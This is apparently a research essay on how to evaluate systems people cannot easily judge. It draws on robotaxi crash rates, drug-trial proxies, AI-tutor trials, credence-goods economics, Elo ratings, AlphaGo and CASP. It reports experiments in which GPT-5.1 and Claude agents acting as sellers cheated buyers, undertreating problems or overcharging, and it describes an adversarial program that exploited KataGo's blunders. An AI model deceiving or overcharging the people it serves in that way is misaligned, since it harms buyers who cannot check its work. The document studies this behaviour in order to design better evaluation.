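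People disagree about how to count even two crashes. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports that a researcher divided Waymo's 127 million miles at the time by two, which gives one death per 64 million miles. That is worse than the human rate of one per 80 million.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that this mixes two measures. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the human figure counts one death over the miles of both cars, whereas the Waymo figure counts a whole death over the miles of the Waymo alone. If every car in a fatal crash is counted, human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles, slightly worse than Waymo. The engineer Phil Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one death per 270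 million miles.

The Argument is right about the mismatch, but two crashes are too few to give a precise fatal crash rate, however they are counted. The 95% confidence interval runs from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Waymo accepts that it doesn't have enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths, and Koopman thinks it will need about 2 billion.

Injuries are common enough to count. Waymo calculates that its cars had roughly 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,020 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. A separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 81% fewer over about 50 million miles, though it relied on Waymo for the mileage.

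The Argument recommends judging safety by these more common outcomes when deaths are too rare, which is reasonable given the size of the effect. Waymo's death rate would match that of human drivers only if its remaining injury crashes were more than five times as deadly as theirs. That seems unlikely, though its crashes could be somewhat deadlier. Henry Liu, an engineer who spoke to Zipper, suspects that robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were down 95%, but only about three occurred, too few to show what happened to deaths alone.

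Waymo's cars very probably cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers on the streets where Waymo counted, but nobody knows how many fewer. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them. In November 2026, California regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). One car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. If so, an injury count would have missed the problem even with freeways included.

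Crash rates also show little about how much better than people a car could drive. Manheim notes that driverless cars have to obey the speed limit, so we don't learn whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

### Waiting for the result

Waymo's figures combine the records of many software versions. Koopman suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, since new software could be much safer or much more dangerous. Waymo answers that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. Both points are fair, because a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week needs more than a year to cover 275 million, and by then its developer may have replaced the software several times.

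Results take even longer in medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and had chosen the molecule by 2021. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval, received a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. By then, the AI methods being tested will be nearly a decade old.

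It will also be only one result. Suppose half of ordinary drugs succeed in Phase 3 and three quarters of AI-designed drugs do. An 80% chance of showing that difference with 95% confidence would require about 23 trials of AI-designed drugs. A developer comparing the drugs designed by this year's model with those designed by last year's can't wait for that many trials.

Developers therefore use measurements they can get sooner. In an earlier trial of rentosertib, which Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but patients mainly want to live longer and feel better, and twelve weeks of breathing tests can't show whether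 they will.

### Better heart rhythm, more deaths

A quick measurement can be accurate and still mislead. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed those beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that hope. Its researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to keep taking it or to take a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

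The extra beats were a sign of heart damage, and suppressing them did not repair it. The drugs could also trigger other, fatal rhythm disturbances. An AI system that ranked drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would have rated these two highly. A more capable system might have found drugs that suppressed the beats even better and killed more people.

The trial also shows how well judging a treatment by its outcomes can work. Nobody needed to understand how the drugs killed people to see that more patients taking them died, and the result overturned what most experts believed.

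Evaluators have better reason to trust a proxy if, in earlier trials of different treatments, the treatments that improved the proxy most also improved the outcome most. Blood pressure does well on this test, because several quite different kinds of drug that lower it also prevent strokes. A correlation between the proxy and the outcome is not enough, since patients with fewer extra heartbeats lived longer, but that did not show that suppressing the extra beats would prolong their lives.

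Even a validated proxy may mispredict the results of a treatment that works in a new way. This is a particular worry with superhuman systems, since people want them partly to find methods that nobody has tried. Developers can limit the risk by using the proxy for early decisions and following the same patients until the real outcome is known, so that they eventually learn if the proxy was wrong.

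### Was it the tutor?

Sometimes the outcome is easy to measure but its cause is not. Huyen gives the example of a product recommendation system. If sales rise after a shop installs it, the cause may be a promotion the shop ran at the same time. The usual remedy is an A/B test, in which the shop randomly chooses which customers see the recommendations. Any promotion affects both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them.

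Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 show what this remedy leaves unsettled:

| Trial | What students got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks with a Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Mathematics scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with an AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
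| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Access to a tutor in courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th. The three results are compatible because the trials differed in the students, the subjects, the software and the way people used it.

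In Tennessee, students seldom used the AI tutor. If offering a tutor affects only the students who use it, then

average effect of the offer = share of students who use it × average effect on those students.

If an AI tutor raises its users' scores by 0.3 standard deviations but only one student in ten uses it, the average score in a trial rises by 0.03. The average rises by the same amount if every student uses the tutor but it barely helps them. A school deciding whether to buy the software needs this average, since its own students may ignore the tutor too. Someone who wants to know how well the AI teaches also has to consider how many students used it.

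Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, so the gain there came from the teachers and the AI tutor together. The stronger students gained most. To find the tutor's share, researchers could give other classes the same sessions with ordinary exercises in place of the AI. At the American university, grades may have been lower because the tutor explained things badly or because students let it do work they needed to do themselves. These problems call for different remedies, but the average doesn't show which one occurred.

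Because they use random assignment, the trials can still establish that a way of using AI helped or harmed a particular group of students. To rank AI systems, evaluators should randomise between the systems while keeping the lessons, teachers and amount of use as similar as possible. That takes more classes, because the difference between two good tutors is usually smaller than the difference between a good tutor and no tutor.

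Randomisation also requires people who are willing to try both options. Doctors who think an AI system's advice is dangerous will not follow it just because a patient was randomly assigned to the AI group.

### Before there are any outcomes

Some decisions, such as whether to release a system at all, must be made before there are any real-world results. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent on 3,000 tasks and sees no serious incidents. By the 3/n rule, the rate of serious incidents is probably below 1 in 1,000. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, there could still be up to 1,000 serious incidents a day. This estimate also holds only if customers' tasks are like the test tasks, which they may not be.

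Simulation can supply experience more easily than real-world use. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that put an open-source driving program through about 6,000 episodes in 936 hours of computing. The program crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. This was more than enough to show that it wasn't ready for the road. But the simulator gave the program the exact position of everything around it, so the test left out perception errors.

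It is harder to use a simulator to show that a very safe car is safe, because the result depends on whether the simulator includes the rare situations in which the car would fail. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers caused these crashes, and a driverless car may crash in ways that no human driver has.

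Releasing the system in stages is often the best response. After n uses without harm, the rate of harm is probably below 3/n, so another n uses should cause no more than about three incidents on average. Going straight to 10n more uses could cause up to about 30. A developer who starts with 3,000 tasks and doubles total use at each stage reaches about 3 million after ten doublings, and can stop whenever something goes wrong.

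New drugs go through a similar sequence, from small trials to large ones. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for driverless cars, and they recommend that regulators plan from the start to revise their rules as evidence comes in. Waymo opened its service to the public one city at a time, and it paused freeway rides nationwide in response to the freeway incidents.

This approach works only if harms appear before the next stage begins and people can tolerate a few of them. A drug that causes cancer after ten years would pass every stage before anyone noticed the harm. If a single incident could kill thousands of people, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon, even the first stage is too late. Developers then have to rely on tests of what the system can do and on expert judgment about what people might do with it.

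### Results that experts have to interpret

Even crash records need some interpretation. The IIHS researchers had records from several companies of 736 crashes on public roads in which automation was driving. To compare these with crashes by human drivers, they had to decide which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and they kept only 22% of them.

People also have to decide which outcome matters. Koopman argues that deaths per person are a better measure than deaths per mile, because convenient robotaxis may lead people to travel more by car. Waymo replies that crashes would increase overall only if its service raised total driving by more than 80%. That figure looks too low if passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, because each mile they gave up would have to be replaced by more than five robotaxi miles before injury crashes increased. It looks too high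 if they would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, since much less extra driving could then increase crashes.

The effects of policy are harder to judge. Suppose a government adopts a tax reform that an AI system designed, and five years later the employment rate is two percentage points higher. Economists would have to estimate what employment would have been without the reform, because they can't observe the same country without it. They may disagree about that estimate as much as they did about the reform itself. Voters may also disagree about whether the extra jobs were worth the higher prices that came with them.

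Research results can also come late and be hard to interpret. An AI system might propose a new theory of ageing that guides a decade of experiments. Some results would match the theory's predictions and others wouldn't, and biologists would have to judge whether the failed predictions refuted the theory or meant it needed a small change. If they couldn't assess the theory when it was new, they might not be able to make that judgment either.

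Evaluators can keep some of the advantages of judging by real-world results if they ask for narrower claims in advance. A government could introduce the tax reform in randomly chosen regions first. It could also ask the AI system to forecast employment, prices and tax revenue in each region, with and without the reform, and score the forecasts later. If the system's forecasts kept beating those of economists, its predictions about the next reform would deserve to be taken seriously, even if nobody could follow its reasoning. People would still have to decide whether the predicted effects were worth having.

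## How do buyers cope with sellers who know more than they do?

Someone whose car has broken down usually can't judge the mechanic's diagnosis, and can't run a randomised trial to compare mechanics. Yet people buy repairs, operations and legal advice every day from sellers who know far more than they do. Economists have studied what protects these buyers, and some of the protections work even if the buyer has no expertise.

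Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. Shoppers can inspect clothes before paying, and wine drinkers find out how good a bottle is by drinking it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose buyers often can't tell, even afterwards, whether they got what they needed. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that some economists also use the term for products like organic food, where buyers know what they want but can't check that they got it. With repairs and medical care, buyers don't know what they need, though they can often see the result.

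### Three ways to cheat a car owner

Suppose a car's cooler leaks. Sometimes a new gasket fixes the leak, and sometimes the car needs a whole new cooler. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use this example to explain what a dishonest mechanic can do:

- Undertreatment: the mechanic replaces the gasket when the car needs a new cooler, and the leak soon comes back.
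- Overtreatment: the mechanic fits a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough.
- Overcharging: the mechanic replaces the gasket and bills the customer for a cooler.

The customer notices only undertreatment, so a working car is weak evidence that the mechanic was honest. A car that needed a gasket runs equally well with a new gasket or a new cooler, and the bill looks the same whether or not the mechanic did the work it lists.

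### Honest service without expert buyers

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, proved that sellers will give every customer the right treatment, even if the customers know nothing about repairs, under three conditions:

1. Customers are alike. They all have the same chance of a big problem and gain the same amount from a solution.
2. Customers are committed. Once a seller has diagnosed the problem, the customer has to let that seller treat it.
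3. There is either liability, meaning that the seller has to solve the problem, or verifiable treatment, meaning that the customer can see which treatment the seller provided and pays the price for that one.

The proof also assumes that every diagnosis is correct, that customers know what each treatment costs the seller, and that sellers are honest when they have nothing to gain from cheating.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies a small market in which four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and solving either is worth 10 to them. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Sellers post a whole-number price for each treatment before buyers choose a seller. A buyer who stays out of the market keeps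 1.6, and a seller without customers earns nothing.

With no rules, a seller earns most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging everyone the higher price, p. Buyers expect this. The cheap treatment has an even chance of solving their problem, so their average gain is

0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p.

Buyers enter the market only if their average gain is at least 1.6, so the price p can be at most 3.4. Sellers make a profit only if p is above 2. The only whole-number price that meets both conditions is 3. Buyers then gain 2 on average and sellers gain 1, although buyers with big problems pay without getting them fixed.

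When buyers can verify which treatment they received, they can work out from the prices what a seller will do. If the cheap treatment is priced at 3 and the expensive one at 6, the seller earns 1 on the cheap treatment and nothing on the expensive one, so everyone will get the cheap one. At 3 and 8, everyone will get the expensive one. At 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. Buyers then pay 5 on average and gain 5. A seller who always gives the expensive treatment has to charge at least 7 to make a profit, so buyers gain at most 3, and they gain only 2 from a seller who always gives the cheap one. Sellers who charge 3 and 7 therefore win all the customers.

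With liability, sellers have to solve the problem but can bill for either treatment, so they charge everyone the higher price. Treatment costs them 4 on average, and competition brings that price down to 5. Buyers again gain 5. Sellers still overcharge buyers with small problems, but buyers know the price in advance, so it works like a flat fee.

| Rule | Price of cheap treatment | Price of expensive treatment | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain per buyer | Total gain in the market |
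|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doesn't matter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiable treatment | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | Doesn't matter | 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

The sellers keep a profit of 1 only because prices are whole numbers. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version, prices can take any value and competition pushes profits to zero.

Either rule doubles the total gain without buyers learning to diagnose anything. With verifiable treatment, buyers need to understand the seller's costs and incentives, which may be much easier to learn than medicine or mechanics. With liability, they only need to compare prices.

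Some real prices resemble these solutions. Many garages charge the same hourly rate for every job, and taxis in many cities charge a fixed fare to the airport. But a flat fee without liability rewards undertreatment. American health maintenance organisations charge members a fixed price, and patients have complained that these organisations give cheap treatments to people who need expensive ones. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the organisations have sought, and sometimes received, relief from liability.

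### When customers can go elsewhere

The flat fee works only if customers commit to staying with the seller after the diagnosis. At a price of 5, people with small problems pay part of the cost of treating big ones. If they were free to leave, a rival who did only small repairs could draw them away with a price of 3, leaving the original seller with customers who cost 6 to treat and pay 5.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, with the costs above, this happens if a diagnosis costs the buyer less than 2. The market then splits into specialists. Customers first visit a cheap garage, and those with big problems go on to an expensive one. Everybody still gets the right treatment, but half pay for two diagnoses. Verifiable treatment avoids this waste, because the price of each treatment stays close to its cost and customers gain nothing by looking elsewhere.

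Second opinions can also discourage overcharging when sellers can't set their own prices. Suppose a seller earns 1 from an honest small repair, but 4 by lying that the problem is big if the customer agrees to the expensive repair. If fewer than one customer in four agrees, the seller earns more by being honest. But second opinions can't eliminate lying. If sellers never lied, customers would have no reason to pay for a second opinion, and then lying would become profitable again. In the model, sellers therefore lie some of the time and customers check some of the time.

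If customers differ and a seller faces little competition, the seller may give an honest diagnosis only to the most profitable customers and sell the rest a treatment they may not need.

### The laboratory test

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 students, who played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. The treatments had the same costs and value as the market above, but sellers also received 1.6 when they made no sale. In the basic version, the experimenters paired each buyer with one seller at random, so there was no competition. The theory predicted no trade without rules and the full possible gains from trade with either rule.

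| Rule | Buyers who traded | Big problems that sellers undertreated | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiable treatment | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | 81% |

Liability worked almost as well as predicted. Verifiable treatment by itself did no better than having no rules, but it worked somewhat better when sellers competed. With competition, the share of possible gains achieved was 13% without rules, 34% with verifiable treatment and 92% with liability. Competition lowered prices by about 2 but did not make sellers more honest overall.

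Verifiable treatment failed partly because only about 4% of sellers' price lists made both treatments equally profitable. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which look fair because they would split the gains equally between an honest seller and a buyer. But at those prices the seller earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one.

Sellers overtreated 40% of small problems even when they posted prices that made both treatments equally profitable, although the theory had assumed that people with nothing to gain from cheating would be honest. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either treatment. For a small problem, the cheap treatment leaves the buyer with 6, while the expensive one leaves the buyer with 2, the same as the seller. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers disliked earning less than their customers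 and overtreated because it didn't reduce their own earnings.

Other sellers were more honest than the theory predicted. Without rules, 27% of them gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Buyers still gained an average of 1.00 per round, less than the 1.60 they would have kept by staying out of the market. When sellers were liable, buyers paid higher prices but gained 2.12.

### Reputation

Dulleck and colleagues also ran versions in which buyers could recognise sellers they had met before. Without other rules or competition, this raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but it did not reduce undertreatment, which was 56%. Buyers' average gain was only 0.75, so reputation seems to have made them more trusting without making sellers much more trustworthy. When treatment was also verifiable and sellers competed, undertreatment was 36%, compared with 60% under verifiable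 treatment alone.

Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found that reputation had much stronger effects in markets where buyers always discovered cheating. In a credence-goods market, a buyer with a small problem is satisfied with a seller who gives everyone the cheap treatment, and may recommend that seller to others with bigger problems.

Buyers in the 2011 experiment knew only their own history with each seller, and sharing experiences may help. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, but the chance to diagnose their own problem did not. However, customers can rate only what they notice, so a garage may still get high ratings from many customers who never learned that their new coolers were unnecessary.

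### Dentists and taxi drivers

Researchers can measure cheating that customers don't notice by sending in customers whose needs the researchers already know. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe how Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty (28%) recommended treatment. Some may have made an honest mistake, but honest mistakes don't easily explain why dentists recommended unnecessary treatment more often when the patient appeared to be of low social status.

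Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe a similar experiment they helped run in Athens, where undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides. Passengers set out in threes, from the same place to the same destination at nearly the same time. One behaved like a local, one spoke Greek but mentioned not knowing the city, and one said the same in English. GPS devices recorded their routes, so the researchers could compare the distances and work out the correct fares.

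About 45% of the drivers took at least a short detour. They took foreigners and Greeks from out of town on longer routes than locals, but the detours added only about 5% to the average distance and cost less than a euro. Drivers overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek speakers on 6%, typically by about 3 euros. Greeks from out of town didn't know the streets, but drivers could expect them to know the national fare rules. Drivers therefore tended to cheat passengers on whatever they seemed not to know. Still, they charged 77% of the foreigners correctly, even though they were unlikely to see them again.

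In both experiments, the researchers could measure honesty without matching the sellers' skill because they had set up cases where they already knew the right answer. Evaluators use the same method when they plant flaws in an AI system's work. The method depends on finding cases with known answers that the seller can't distinguish from ordinary ones.

### Paying the adviser and the seller separately

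Another way to protect buyers is to stop the person who makes the diagnosis from profiting from the treatment. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies for this reason. In Japan, where doctors often sold the drugs they prescribed, Toshiaki Iizuka found that they tended to prescribe drugs with higher profit margins, even after he accounted for patients' health. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a study by Baker of American doctors who were not radiologists but bought MRI scanners. These doctors ordered far more scans once they could bill for them instead of referring patients elsewhere.

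Separating diagnosis from repair has drawbacks, since a mechanic who has already opened the gearbox to find the fault can often fix it most cheaply. Dulleck and colleagues cite research by Afendulis and Kessler on coronary artery disease, which found that combining diagnosis and treatment raised costs but under some conditions also improved patients' health.

Separation suits AI evaluation well, because testing a system seldom involves building it. An auditor who earns the same fee whether a system passes or fails is like a seller who earns the same from either treatment. But if the auditor hopes the developer will hire them again, they have a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for this audit is fixed.

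### Markets of AI agents

AI agents might be able to solve these problems, since a buyer's agent could know as much as the seller and work out the seller's incentives from the prices. Erlei and Meub tested this by having copies of GPT-5.1 play all the buyers and sellers in the market described above. Some sellers had no stated objective. Others were told to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise their combined earnings with the buyer.

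In one-round markets with no rules, sellers given no objective and sellers told to maximise their own earnings always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Buyers entered only when sellers were told to maximise combined earnings, because those sellers set very low prices. With liability, every buyer entered regardless of the sellers' objective.

With verifiable treatment, buyers did not interpret prices as the theory predicts. Sellers without an objective charged 4 and 7 on average, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. Buyers should have expected to gain only 5 − 4 = 1 and stayed out, but all of them entered, and undertreatment was widespread. Sellers told to maximise their own earnings charged 5 and 9, which made both treatments equally profitable. No buyer entered, although honest treatment at those prices would have given them an average gain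 of 3. Staying out turned out to be wise, because those sellers were planning to cheat anyway.

Over 16 rounds, competition brought prices down and most buyers took part, but the cheating continued. AI sellers with no objective, or with only the objective of earning more, undertreated 87% to 100% of big problems. Human sellers under the same rules had undertreated 36% to 73%. AI sellers told to care about fairness undertreated at most 5%, and those told to maximise combined earnings at most 13%.

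Reputation had inconsistent effects. Without other rules, letting buyers recognise sellers raised the buyers' total earnings from 103 to 184 when sellers had no objective, but cut them from 160 to 55 when the sellers' objective was to maximise their own earnings. Four buyers who stayed out for all 16 rounds would have earned 102.

GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and a newer model might be more honest or a better judge of incentives. The instructions also asked each agent to act as a participant and find a strategy, which may have encouraged it to treat cheating as part of a game. The most generous sellers, those who maximised combined earnings, set their prices so low that they lost money on average, so they would not survive in a real market.

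### Disclosing what an AI seller wants

If a one-sentence instruction can make an AI seller honest, buyers would benefit from seeing that instruction. Erlei tested this by having human buyers and sellers play a single round for real money. Sellers could let the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet set their prices and choose the treatments. Some sellers could also choose the model's objective. Buyers always knew which sellers had delegated, and some also saw the objective.

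When sellers could choose the objective and there were no other rules, disclosure raised the share of buyers who entered from 66% to 80%. Participants' earnings rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. The share of buyers who chose a seller whose AI maximised that seller's earnings fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who chose one whose AI maximised combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%. When every AI seller had to maximise its owner's earnings, disclosure lowered the share of buyers who entered from 70% to 56%, but the buyers' average gain rose from 1.2 to 2.1 because fewer of them accepted bad deals.

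Liability raised earnings by about 35 percentage points, compared with about 20 for disclosure. It also removed the difference in trust between human and AI sellers. In a separate part of the study without delegation, when there were no rules, 66% of buyers approached human sellers and between 44% and 50% approached AI sellers. With liability, the figure was about 78% for both.

The disclosed objectives were informative because the experimenter guaranteed that they were genuine. A real buyer would need to know that the seller had given the AI the disclosed objective and that the AI followed it. Sellers in the experiment did not know that buyers might see the objective, so they had no reason to choose one just to attract customers.

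Sellers can also cheat when their objective includes the buyers' earnings. In markets made up entirely of AI agents, Claude overcharged buyers 92% of the time when it had to maximise buyers' and sellers' combined earnings under liability. Overcharging didn't conflict with this objective because it moves money from the buyer to the seller without changing the total.

### How far institutions can replace judgment

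Even if the breakdown thesis is right, people may get good service from AI systems they can't evaluate, as buyers of credence goods sometimes do. Suppose a company sells tax advice from a superhuman AI system and promises to pay any penalty caused by a mistake. Customers can compare this guarantee with those of other companies without understanding tax law.

But the guarantee covers only failures that somebody can observe. If the system claims a deduction that the law doesn't allow, the tax office may notice and impose a penalty. If it overlooks a deduction, the customer pays too much and probably never finds out. A company that pays for penalties but not for missed deductions has a reason to make its system too cautious.

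Failures can also be hard to prove. Kerschbamer and Sutter give the example of a patient with severe headaches, who knows whether a treatment worked but can't easily prove it to a court. A repaired car may break down weeks later because of bad work, an unrelated fault or the owner's neglect. The delay makes it harder to tell who was responsible, as it does with other real-world results.

Buyers can also struggle to verify which treatment they received. A mechanic can hand over a broken part from another car as proof of a repair. A customer who pays for answers from an expensive AI model may be unable to tell whether a cheaper one wrote them. Records of which model ran could settle that question, but they wouldn't show whether the customer needed the expensive model.

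A more basic difference is that the theory concerns honesty, while evaluators also want to measure ability. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that sellers always know what is wrong, and deliberately leave out differences in skill. The developer of a superhuman system may be no better than its customers at judging the system's advice. Liability would give the developer a strong reason to find out how often the advice is wrong, but not a method for doing so. That reason is also much weaker when the possible damage exceeds what the company could ever pay.

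In the theory, second opinions protect buyers because the other seller makes a separate and correct diagnosis. AI systems often share errors, so a second system may repeat the first one's mistake. Patients who unknowingly consult the same model through two companies may get no protection.

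## How were earlier superhuman systems measured?

People have already measured superhuman ability in games, biology and weather forecasting. The three fields used very different evaluators, and none relied on experts' opinions of the output.

### Ratings that need no judge

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for human chess players. Engels and colleagues used its formula for the chance of winning in their oversight games. In chess, where a win scores 1 and a draw 0.5, the same formula gives the expected score per game. For a player rated d points above the opponent, that is

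E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with a 400-point rating lead should therefore score about 0.91 points per game, or 91 points over 100 games. The formula predicts only the total, which could come from 91 wins and 9 losses or from 82 wins and 18 draws.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 10 for top players. A favourite with a 400-point lead gains 0.9 points for a win, and loses 4.1 for a draw or 9.1 for a defeat. A player whose rating is too high will keep scoring less than expected, so the rating will fall until the expected scores match the actual ones.

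The rules of chess determine who won, and anyone who knows them can confirm a checkmate, so nobody has to judge the quality of the play. Huyen notes that it is easier to say who won a game than to say how strong one move was.

### Engines against engines

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. After that, champions had little reason to play serious matches against the best engines. Engines could still be rated through games against each other, because Elo's formula doesn't require human players.

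Measurement improved in one respect, because chess engines can play far more games than people can. An engine with a 10-point Elo lead should average 0.514 points per game. If there were no draws, it would take about 4,800 games for that average to be two standard errors above an even score of 0.5. A world championship match lasts about 14 games, but a group of computers can play thousands overnight.

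Canary Institute expects that once AI passes every human at a task, people will be able to compare AI systems with each other only "for a little bit longer" before they are "flying truly blind". Its own scale rates a system by how rare a person who could match it would be, so the scale ends when nobody can. Elo ratings need only opponents that sometimes win or draw against each other. A chess engine that won every game would have no finite rating, but a new engine usually has slightly weaker predecessors to play against. Chess testers have relied on comparisons between engines for about twenty years.

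Chess engines' ratings lost their connection to human ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every engine's rating would leave the predicted results between engines unchanged, so a list of engines needs an arbitrary starting point. Public lists rate the best engines above 3,600, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. If the two scales were comparable, Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.6 points in 100 games against a 3,600-rated engine, but engines and people hardly ever play each other, and nobody has tested this prediction.

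Chaining the groups together through older engines doesn't fully solve this, because Elo's formula assumes that odds multiply. If engine A is a 10-to-1 favourite against a grandmaster and engine B is a 10-to-1 favourite against A, B should be a 100-to-1 favourite against the grandmaster. That may be wrong if B beats A by exploiting A's particular weaknesses.

In one extreme case, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go engine. By Elo's formula, that puts the program about 600 points above KataGo. But it won by luring KataGo into blunders and was not a good Go player in general, so a single rating can't describe both its results against KataGo and its overall skill.

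Frequent draws also make it hard to tell very strong engines apart. An engine that wins 2 games and draws 98 leads its opponent by only 7 Elo points, and two engines that drew every game against each other would look equal even if one were better at chess. Testers therefore start many games from openings that favour one side, and have each engine play both sides. This produces more wins and losses, which makes differences in strength easier to see.

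### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's. Players usually avoided such moves because they seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. One English-language commentator thought it was a mistake, and the other, the professional player Michael Redmond, called it very strange. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about one time in 10,000.

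AlphaGo won the game, and many professionals came to admire move 37. A panel grading AlphaGo move by move would probably have marked it down, but the result of the game didn't depend on anyone's grades.

AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that move 37 was good, because AlphaGo played more than a hundred moves in that game and could have won despite a poor one. To test the move, evaluators could have a strong engine play thousands of games from the position after move 37, and thousands more from the position after the move that experts preferred. If Black, AlphaGo's side, won 56% of the first set and 53% of the second, that would be good evidence for move 37. The evidence would hold only for players about as strong as that engine, and it would take thousands of games to assess one move.

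Results can also show that a system's assessment of its own position was wrong. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said during the match that it had made its mistake on move 79 but had not detected it until around move 87. An evaluator who relied on AlphaGo's confidence would have been misled between those moves, but the final result was clear to everyone.

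### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Laboratories can work out the shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but this can take months or years. Since 1994, researchers have held a contest called CASP every two years to test how well computers can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

The contest has four steps:

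1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published.
2. The organisers release the sequences.
3. Teams submit their predicted structures.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures.

No team can copy the answer, because it isn't public yet. CASP (2026) also bars assessors from entering the parts of the contest they assess.

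The best-known score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the one measured in the laboratory and calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages. If 70% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 89.5. A stricter version, GDT_HA, halves the four distances.

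DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered the CASP structure-prediction contest in 2020 and largely solved the problem for single proteins. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median score of the best predictions rose above 90 and that many predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. Scoring the predictions did not require understanding how AlphaFold 2 made them.

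### When the ruler is no finer than the object

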